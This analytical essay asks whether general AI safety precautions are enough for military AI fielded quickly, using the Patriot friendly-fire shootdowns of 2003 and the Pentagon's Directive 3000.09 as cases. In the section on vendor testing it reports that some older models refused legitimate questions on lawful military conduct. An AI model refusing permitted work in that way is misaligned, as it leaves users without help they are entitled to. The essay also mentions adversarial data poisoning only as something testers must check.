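# Whether ordinary safety precautions suffice for military AI deployed under pressure to move quickly

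## General precautions and controls written for particular military uses

Military artificial intelligence is any use of AI by armed forces, from drafting memos to proposing bombing targets. Companies and civilian agencies use much of the same software, with the same safety measures. The vendor tests it, a security office clears it for the network, officials fill in a risk assessment, and a person reads the output before acting on it. These are general precautions, meant for any use of AI. Armed forces also have use-specific controls, each written for one kind of military use. An example is a rule that senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before anyone builds it. It is an open question whether the general precautions suffice when the stakes are high and the schedule is short.

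Events in 2026 gave the question some urgency. In January the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, issued a strategy that calls for frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the best available capability) to be in use within 30 days of release. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that followed, US commanders used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In October a congressional watchdog published a report on the Pentagon's AI projects. Officials acknowledged that the projects do not always adhere closely to the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). Any assessment of a precaution should therefore consider whether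 it was applied as well as whether it would work.

### Three kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The American Patriot air-defence system in its "auto-fire" mode is an example. If such a weapon misidentifies a friend as an enemy, it will shoot unless something stops it.

A decision-support system recommends, ranks or summarises while a person makes the formal decision. One example is the Maven Smart System, through which US commanders used Claude in the Iran campaign. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that such software can be used at almost any stage of targeting, from building the target list to judging the damage afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon acts only during the attack. An error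 in decision support does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

General-purpose assistants answer questions and draft text, and as agents they use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. The Pentagon provides such assistants through its portal GenAI.mil, which first offered Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

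These kinds overlap. The Patriot also has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and switching to it turns an autonomous weapon into something close to decision support. Claude, a general-purpose model, became part of a targeting system inside Maven. Blanchard and Bruun add that an operator who passively approves every recommendation has in effect turned decision support into an autonomous weapon. A safety rule attached to a type of product can therefore miss a change in how people use it, such as when a model approved for drafting memos is used to rank targets without evidence that it can do so.

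### How the general precautions work

In vendor testing, the developer checks a model before release by running it through benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) and having people try to provoke harmful output. Kane and Chaudhry see a conflict of interest in the Pentagon's reliance on companies to assess their own products. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed widely used safety benchmarks and found that they test for such things as toxicity, misinformation and bias but leave out the rules of military operations. It presents a benchmark of 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when and how troops may use force) and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. One question concerns an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm is not excessive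 in relation to the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions.

Some of the older models in that study refused to answer questions about lawful conduct, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their filters against violence. Civilian precautions can therefore block legitimate military work as well as provide too little protection. The benchmark is limited because it tests whether a model can choose the right rule from three options, not whether it can apply that rule to blurred video of a street.

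Usage policies are the vendor's terms on what customers may not do with a model. The vendor can enforce them by blocking requests or ending the contract.

To complete a risk-management checklist, an office lists what could go wrong, rates how likely and how bad each outcome is, and records what it has done about it. A named official then signs to accept the remaining risk. The government's civilian AI rules take much the same approach.

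Accreditation, also called authority to operate, is formal permission to run software on a government network after a review of whether the software would expose the network to attack. Kane and Chaudhry write that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months and covers one fixed configuration, so a model that its maker updates every few months may have changed before it is authorised. The trade publication MeriTalk (2026) reported that Daniel Corbin, a technical director in the US Marine Corps, told a conference that his team treats AI like traditional IT during security certification. That approach can miss errors such as mistaking a school for a barracks, because it leaves out capability evaluation, which tests whether a system does what its vendor claims, under what conditions, and how it fails.

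Human review is a general precaution in which a person checks the AI's output before anyone acts on it. Its value depends on how much time the reviewer has and whether they have any information that did not come from the AI.

### Controls for particular military uses

Legal review is the earliest of these controls. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The duty plainly covers autonomous weapons. It is less clear whether it covers decision-support software, and Blanchard and Bruun report that states have yet to address that question systematically. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that a review is due when the software is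 part of a weapon platform or influences how troops use weapons. The question will matter more if *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) is right about a dramatic rise in software that can target an adversary autonomously.

Timing is another difficulty, because a system that keeps learning may change after lawyers have reviewed it. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for guidance in the review of cyber weapons, which also change after their first use. Legal reviews and other assurance work take place during procurement, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) has examined how states are changing procurement to adopt military AI faster. SIPRI treats the reforms as an opportunity to build legal obligations into contracts, but they could just as easily leave less time for review.

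In operational testing, real users try a system in realistic combat conditions, and people independent of the programme run the test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to do this for AI. Testers hold back a dataset that the developers never see. It must resemble real operations, allow for false or faulty inputs, and include examples unlike those in the training data. Testers must also attack the AI itself, for example by poisoning its data or deceiving it into a wrong answer, and be able to detect when incoming data begins to drift after fielding. These requirements are demanding, but the manual as issued in December 2024 does not apply them to generative AI, which includes chatbots and the agents built on them. It leaves generative AI for an update once test procedures mature. The manual as issued therefore did not cover the models that are meant to be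 in use within a month under the January strategy.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the engagement of a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff make a positive identification in the "fix" step, establishing what an object is from its appearance, electronic signals or other observed physical evidence. In the "target" step, they check the proposed attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement, and estimate the collateral damage, or incidental harm to civilians and civilian property. A military lawyer must be immediately available. If it becomes apparent before or during the attack that the target is unlawful, the attack must stop.

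The 2018 edition of the doctrine encourages commanders to automate the steps where possible, but warns them against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". Commanders are often the people under the most pressure to act quickly, and they may depart from the doctrine when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it, though they cannot waive the law of war. They also set the acceptable level of risk, including risk to civilians, for time-sensitive targets.

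Senior approval moves a decision away from the person who would otherwise make it. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to approve certain systems before development and again before fielding.

An outright ban goes further by removing case-by-case judgement. GIGA, a German research institute, calls for binding prohibitions on unpredictable autonomous weapons, arguing that no single person understands or controls such a system well enough to be legally responsible for what it does. Article 36, a campaign group named after the review clause, wants rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. Such rules would cover decision-support systems as well as weapons.

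### What differs between war and civilian use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread gradually because regulation, caution and the cost of changing how people work slow it down. But they make an exception for military AI, as an article in Lawfare notes. In Frazier and Sullivan's *Scaling Laws* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, says one reason is that strategic competition rewards speed.

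The most obvious difference between military and civilian use is that military systems face an opponent. Every AI system is exposed to distribution shift, meaning that conditions in use differ from those in testing. For example, a model that learned to recognise trucks in the desert may misread them in snow. Such shifts are mostly accidental in civilian life, but in war the enemy causes them deliberately by using decoys and camouflage, jamming sensors, or spoofing them with false signals. Test scores are therefore least informative where the enemy has had time to study the system. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes a US soldier in a Pacific exercise who paired a reconnaissance drone with a small piloted drone to improve targeting. This worked in permissive conditions, but adoption at that speed leaves little time to find out what happens under jamming.

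Militaries also get little evidence of whether a model was right, and they get it late. An army may never learn who was in a building it struck, whereas a lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted and can correct its model. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff procedure, the first assessment after a strike confirms that the weapon hit and estimates the damage, but does not establish that the target was the right one. Secrecy makes this worse, because the outside researchers who find many of the faults in civilian models cannot examine classified systems. Even insiders may struggle to find faults. Kreps argues that commanders cannot diagnose their own mistakes if a targeting system keeps no reliable logs.

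Finally, a mistaken strike does irreversible harm, and the people it kills cannot appeal. Their families seldom have an office in the attacking country to write to. When a civilian agency wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person can complain, and the agency also learns from the complaint that something is wrong with its software. Human review may therefore be the last safeguard before a strike, whereas in civilian use it is backed up by appeals and lawsuits.

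That makes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, more serious than it would be in an office. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) lists it with the opacity of machine learning among the things that erode a decision-maker's capacity to apply the law. A heavy workload makes the bias worse. If a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and each one needs an hour of a review team's time, reviewing them all takes about 42 teams working around the clock. With only ten teams, each target gets less than 15 minutes.

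People can also make mistakes without trusting a machine too much, so having a person in the loop does not guarantee safety. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. According to Kreps, investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress.

### Four positions

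Few people say outright that general precautions are enough, but some practices come close to treating them that way, such as the Marine Corps' habit of certifying AI as ordinary IT. There is a reasonable case for relying on them, because much military AI does office work, which civilian safeguards suit fairly well, and every extra approval delays tools that troops could use. Tomer Atzili, who leads frontier AI work in the US Navy department's information office, told the conference that MeriTalk covered that the Pentagon has traditionally weighed the risk of action and given less attention to the "risk of inaction". Delay can also make units less safe, since those without an approved tool may use an unvetted commercial one. But a security check does not make users more sceptical or measure a tool's performance. At the same conference, Atzili warned that some personnel trust AI too much,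 and Robert Keisler, a Navy data-science manager, wanted performance measures in place before anyone approves a use.

The second position is that existing military law and command responsibility are enough. The law of war applies whether a target came from an analyst or from software. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, weigh the expected harm against the advantage and take precautions, and a commander answers for the result. Blanchard and Bruun note that states already agree that military AI must comply with this law and that humans remain legally responsible. On this view, new rules would be redundant and might suggest that the old duties had lapsed. The objection is that responsibility works only if someone can reconstruct why a strike happened, which is difficult when a model's reasoning is opaque and dozens of people made the relevant choices, some of them at a software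 company years earlier. A commander who relied in good faith on a wrong recommendation may also have broken no rule.

Kane and Chaudhry hold the third position, that general precautions are a minimum and that particular uses need further controls. They would speed up security accreditation, with provisional approval as the default for models that change often, but keep capability evaluation as a separate requirement that nobody may relax. A model that has never shown its accuracy against human analysts, they write, "has no business in a targeting cell". Kreps similarly wants common thresholds for how confident a system must be before operators act without further review, and a record of the model version and evidence behind each recommendation. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress urges Congress to write safeguards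 into the annual defence bill. This position is weakest on capacity, since Kane and Chaudhry themselves say that the Pentagon cannot currently staff the evaluations they want and that methods for testing these models barely exist. If nobody can run a mandatory test, it will either stop deployment or become a formality.

The fourth position is that no control works unless the pace slows. Blanchard and Bruun's analysis supplies the reasoning, although they do not go that far. Faster decisions mean more attacks before better information arrives, and less opportunity for anyone to question the machine. If the checks consist of human attention, adding more of them without adding time leaves less attention for each. The usual reply is that an adversary will not slow down too. The argument also conflates the speed at which a military adopts a system with the speed at which it fights with it. A force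 could spend three years testing a targeting system and still use it to approve strikes in seconds, or field one in a month and require an hour's review of every target. Slowing adoption helps with untested models and slowing operations helps with automation bias, but neither can substitute for the other.

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and particular cases can test it. The most useful questions about each case are what precaution was in force, who could waive it, what it caught and what it missed. It matters who could waive the precaution because a safeguard that the person in a hurry can set aside offers least protection when the hurry is greatest. What it caught is the hardest to find out. A strike that a reviewer stopped rarely makes the news, so the public record makes precautions look worse than they are. What it missed separates the positions most sharply. If the precaution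 missed an error because nobody applied it, the remedy may be discipline and staff. An error that got past a careful application of every general precaution is much better evidence for a different kind of control.

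## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot's software applied criteria that engineers had written in advance, so it was much simpler than today's AI models. But in automatic mode it fired unless somebody stopped it, and investigators published enough detail to trace the errors step by step.

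Patriot's job in the 2003 Iraq war was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to the public summary of a classified report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March. The following account comes from *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry.

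A Patriot battery's radar picked up the Tornado, and the computer compared its flight profile with those of hostile missiles. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. The jet met these criteria as it began its descent.

The battery then queried the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio signal. The battery's encrypted query, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado did not answer, most likely because the power supply to its IFF equipment had failed without setting off a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. This kind of query cannot distinguish an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft with broken equipment, because neither answers.

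The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the wider view of the airspace that might have shown the track was friendly. They fired, and the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the track if they had waited, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

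US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command blamed the failed IFF equipment, concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules and found no negligence. The British board treated the IFF failure as one of several factors, along with the broad criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the missing communications. The British explanation is more useful for avoiding a repeat, because IFF equipment will sometimes fail and the other safeguards should still prevent a shootdown when it does. The person who reviewed this engagement got almost all their information from the system under review.

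### The F/A-18

The next day a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt no one, the Associated Press reported. Pilots were already worried about Patriot. Lieutenant Nathan White, an F/A-18 pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding the batteries was one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003).

Commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by adding a human check. Batteries kept their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the human errors involved.

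On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, attributes such "ghost tracks" to Patriot radars that were close together and tracking the same aircraft, so that their pulses produced a false missile trajectory. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, the newest type, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker detected White's jet near the false missile's expected position.

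Central Command gave a slightly different account, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Its published summary did not explain the misidentification, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. If Ding's explanation is right, the agreement between the two batteries provided very little confirmation, because interference between radars can mislead both at once.

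The standby rule failed within two weeks. It depended on the tactical director knowing, and remembering under stress, that "ready" meant "fire" in that mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### How often Patriot was wrong

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Ding gives 25% because he also counts the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.

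The error rate is much lower when measured against friendly flights. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. But there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged, so even very rare mistakes made up a large share of its engagements. To keep friendly aircraft to 1% of its engagements, Patriot would have needed an error rate of roughly one in 450,000 flights.

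At the wartime rate, a trial with 500 friendly flights would have had about a 2% chance of even one shootdown. Two events are too few to fix the rate precisely, but the chance would still be low if the estimate were far off. A realistic trial could therefore have ended without an accident and created false confidence. Testers would have had to look for the misclassifications that come before a shootdown, or deliberately create the conditions that cause them.

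Patriot's main job was missile defense, and the board judged eight of its nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. No Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Switching the system off would also have put those forces at risk by leaving them less protected against missiles.

### Why crews trusted the automatic mode

Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects flew that high, and Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft.

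The Army at first recognised the difference. When it fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles that arrived too fast for operators to handle each step themselves. Patriot seemed to do well against them, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley drafted a paper warning about this reliance but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then cut the training and experience of its crews. By 2003, according to his 2007 study, Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question".

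The Defense Science Board agreed that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It considered this design right for a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to Iraq, where there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

Patriot had already failed once because conditions differed from what its designers expected. In February 1991, a battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. A timing error had built up because the computer had run for a long time without a restart. Ding notes that specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer that long.

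### Whether the Army had hurried

Haste explains only a small part of the 2003 shootdowns. Patriot had been in service for 19 years, and Ding traces its software problems to a 1985 modernisation contract. Testers had already found the main weakness. Hawley's 2007 study refers to a series of operational tests in which the software misclassified tracks. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, said joint trials in the early 1990s had also exposed problems in telling friend from foe, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4, a friend-or-foe identification system, had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix.

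Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. It sets the requirements at the start, the contractor builds to them, and soldiers try the result near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley describes the same problem as an insider. Developers never fully corrected the misclassification, and information about it did not reach operator training.

The battery that shot down the Tornado was on duty before its communications equipment arrived, which makes it a better example of haste than the PAC-3 interceptor. *PAC-3 Production to Continue Despite Program Shortcomings* (Boese, 2002) reported that in June 2002 the general in charge of US missile defence recommended continuing the PAC-3's deployment, although it had failed in each of its last four intercept tests. The Army postponed a decision on full-rate production but kept buying missiles, and FlightGlobal put the next operational tests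 about a year away. But those tests mostly concerned whether interceptors would launch and hit their targets, whereas in 2003 they hit aircraft that should never have been targets. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, also reported that most of the successful intercepts in the war used the older PAC-2.

The case is evidence against relying on use-specific testing alone, as well as against haste. Patriot did one job, had decades of development behind it and went through military tests designed for weapons. The tests caught the misclassification, but the Army was free to field the system without fixing it and to drop its own guidance against the automatic mode. Even the requirement for "positive human control" had little effect, in Hawley's experience, because nobody had clearly defined it and developers could claim to meet it by putting a person at the console.

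Kane and Chaudhry use Patriot as a warning about language models, and present it as a system "whose failure modes no one has mapped". Hawley's evidence suggests that people had mapped the failures and the Army did not act, which is more troubling. Kane and Chaudhry also write that, according to the task force, operators had no way to question the sensor data. In its public summary, the task force is more cautious and calls for more operator control. The comparison with language models is still reasonable, because Patriot was a mature system with a single job and it failed when conditions changed, while testers of a newer model that does many jobs have far more conditions to cover. Patriot's record cannot show how often such a model would fail.

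### The opposite error on the *Vincennes*

The Patriot operators in Iraq believed incorrect data, whereas the crew of the USS *Vincennes* had largely correct data when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's Aegis system recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported it as descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. They had about four minutes between its appearance on radar and the decision to fire. Training crews to doubt the system would have been sensible for Patriot but possibly harmful on the *Vincennes*.

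Ding argues that the design of Aegis made this error likely. The display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar equipment, had pushed for such an indicator. He concedes that some of his managers' objections were valid, including the lack of display space and the risk of overloading operators.

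It is also possible that Aegis reassigned the airliner's track number without alerting anyone. If so, the crew asked for an update and correctly read the data they received, but the data described a US Navy aircraft landing elsewhere.

Government auditors had found that the trials of Aegis were unrealistic because crews could work out the general direction, timing and type of the test threat in advance. The auditors did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight did not affect the answers.

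### What changed afterwards

Defenders of the existing approach can reply that the armed forces learned from these accidents. The quickest change came after the loss of the F/A-18, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Patriot units did not fire again during the campaign, and no more Iraqi missiles came. Hawley considers the lack of further attacks lucky, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission to fire. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

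Other changes took longer. The Army added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and began teaching operators how to question the computer's classification of a track. It also developed a software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults the war exposed. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry called for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

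There is little evidence on whether these measures worked. Hawley reports that the Army did not lengthen training substantially and still moved people out of Patriot crews before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 also recurred in operational tests of later software, especially when a test departed from its script. He gives no rate for these errors, so it is unclear whether they had become less common.

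Friendly fire from air defences has continued. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US F/A-18 in December 2024 and narrowly missed another aircraft. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026, early in the Iran war. It does not name the weapon, so the Kuwaiti incident cannot be counted for or against the changes to Patriot.

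## Rules for autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The United States had no general policy on autonomous weapons when Patriot shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18. The Pentagon issued one in 2012, Directive 3000.09, and revised it in January 2023. The directive is the most developed American control written for a particular kind of military AI. A second such control requires a human to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. It differs from the directive in that a machine cannot qualify to make that decision by passing a test.

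### One weapon's route through Directive 3000.09

An operator might launch a small armed drone that flies to an area ten kilometres square, searches for one model of air-defence vehicle and attacks any it finds. The operator can call it off while the radio link holds. The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out what must happen before troops can use such a weapon.

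The drone's developers first have to classify it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as one formation of tanks. A model of vehicle is too general to count as a specific group, so this drone is autonomous even though the operator can call it off. If the operator instead selected one column of vehicles, the drone would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior reviews. A working group of officials can advise on doubtful cases, but only if a military service or agency asks.

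The design must let the weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve each attack. For this drone, the judgement might consist of choosing the area, the time and the type of vehicle. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a Pentagon official says the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text is looser, since it lets officials approve autonomous weapons.

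The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the drone before formal development begins. They check that it will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else break off or get further instructions. They also check that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The developers must have a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests.

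Testers then try the drone against an opponent who adapts, such as by using decoys or jamming, and look for unexpected behaviour. The duty to test applies however the Pentagon buys the weapon. The directive leaves the detailed methods to other documents, including the 2024 test manual, which as issued did not cover generative AI. If the drone's planning software included a language model, the testers would have to test it without an agreed method. They would not have to rule out every mistake, because the directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

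The drone must pass a second senior review before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers now need results as well as plans. Tests must have shown how the drone performs under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators must have adequate training, lawyers must have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes that could cause failures.

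Approval covers only the weapon and uses that officials reviewed. If an update lets the drone attack trucks, or commanders want to use it in cities, it must go through both reviews again, provided the difference is substantial enough. This rule suits AI well because a software update can change what a weapon does without changing its appearance. But someone has to notice that the change is substantial, and Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted more clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs review.

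### Exemptions, exclusions and the waiver

Four classes of weapon skip the senior reviews, although they still need testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

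Patriot in automatic mode would probably fall into the second class, so the senior reviewers might never see it today. It would still have to meet the directive's requirements for testing and for displays that operators can readily understand, which bear directly on what went wrong in 2003. But Army tests had already found that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft. The Army lacked someone outside the programme who would refuse to field the system until engineers fixed it, and the senior review could provide that.

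The directive's other exclusions include cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last category covers most decision-support software. A program that ranks targets for a human to approve is outside the directive if it is separate from any weapon. If it is part of a weapon system, the directive treats ranking as a semi-autonomous function, which needs testing but no senior review. Some of the Pentagon's most senior officials would review the imagined drone twice, but they might never review software that proposes 1,000 targets a day.

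The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any official who conducts them. The testing requirements and the human-judgement standard still apply. It is a strength that a commander in the field cannot waive the reviews, but the deputy secretary helps run the department that sets the deadlines. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

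The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (text in AGORA) requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, giving its reasons, the weapon concerned and the expected duration. This makes a waiver harder to hide but does not prevent a bad one, because the weapon could be used throughout a whole campaign before the notice is due.

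It is hard to tell whether the reviewers have stopped dangerous weapons, approved everything or had very few weapons to review. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2019, seven years after the Pentagon created the senior review, the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through it. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

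### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI across national security. The update must fit a policy of both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and testing rigorously, so it could plausibly loosen or tighten the reviews. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update might radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare.

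Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the timetable a week later. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he questioned whether the Pentagon had analysed how changes might endanger its own troops, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He argued that weaker reviews would make friendly fire and civilian deaths more likely, and that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an incident. An adversary would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego also asked how the revised policy would treat targeting recommendations from decision-support systems.

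The deadline was 3 September. Three months later there was no public sign of a revised directive. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, but outsiders can still examine only the 2023 text.

### Pressure from the drone programmes

The Pentagon has meanwhile made plans to field drones faster. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission includes working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", which the planners intend to discuss with Congress. They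 write that if Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

This leaves Directive 3000.09 unchanged but exposes a gap in it. The 2023 text makes the military services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for testing autonomous weapons and submitting them for review. It requires other combatant commands to use weapons as approved, on the assumption that somebody else developed them. If the new command develops weapons itself, the revised directive should specify who in the command must test them and submit them for review.

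Counter-drone weapons are under more immediate pressure. After Hegseth issued guidance in late September to speed up their approval, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Under a corrected version issued on 5 November, officials are to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

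The correction also routes completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. Hegseth also removed a line that would have had that deputy help coordinate a fielding review. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes, which may be purely administrative.

Many counter-drone weapons defend bases under an operator's supervision, or only jam, so they would be exempt from the senior reviews. Testing and legal review are the main checks left, and an official who holds up a request until either one is finished can now expect the delay to be reported. Delays are worth counting because unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases, and an undefended base is also dangerous. But a record of delays alone is one-sided. A repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses would help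 to balance it, and *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a draft defence bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June would create one.

### Whether the directive is sufficient, too slow or out of date

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. He was not especially worried about the 2026 update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The text partly supports him, since it defines autonomy by what a weapon does and so applies to kinds of AI that did not exist in 2023. Its human-judgement standard can also suit both a missile interceptor and a slow-flying drone.

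The Patriot case is a reason to doubt that wanting a reliable weapon is enough, because the Army presumably wanted one then too. Horowitz himself thought Congress could usefully write into law the human role in decisions to use force. The Senate committee's bill would put the review process into law, which would make it harder for a later secretary to drop.

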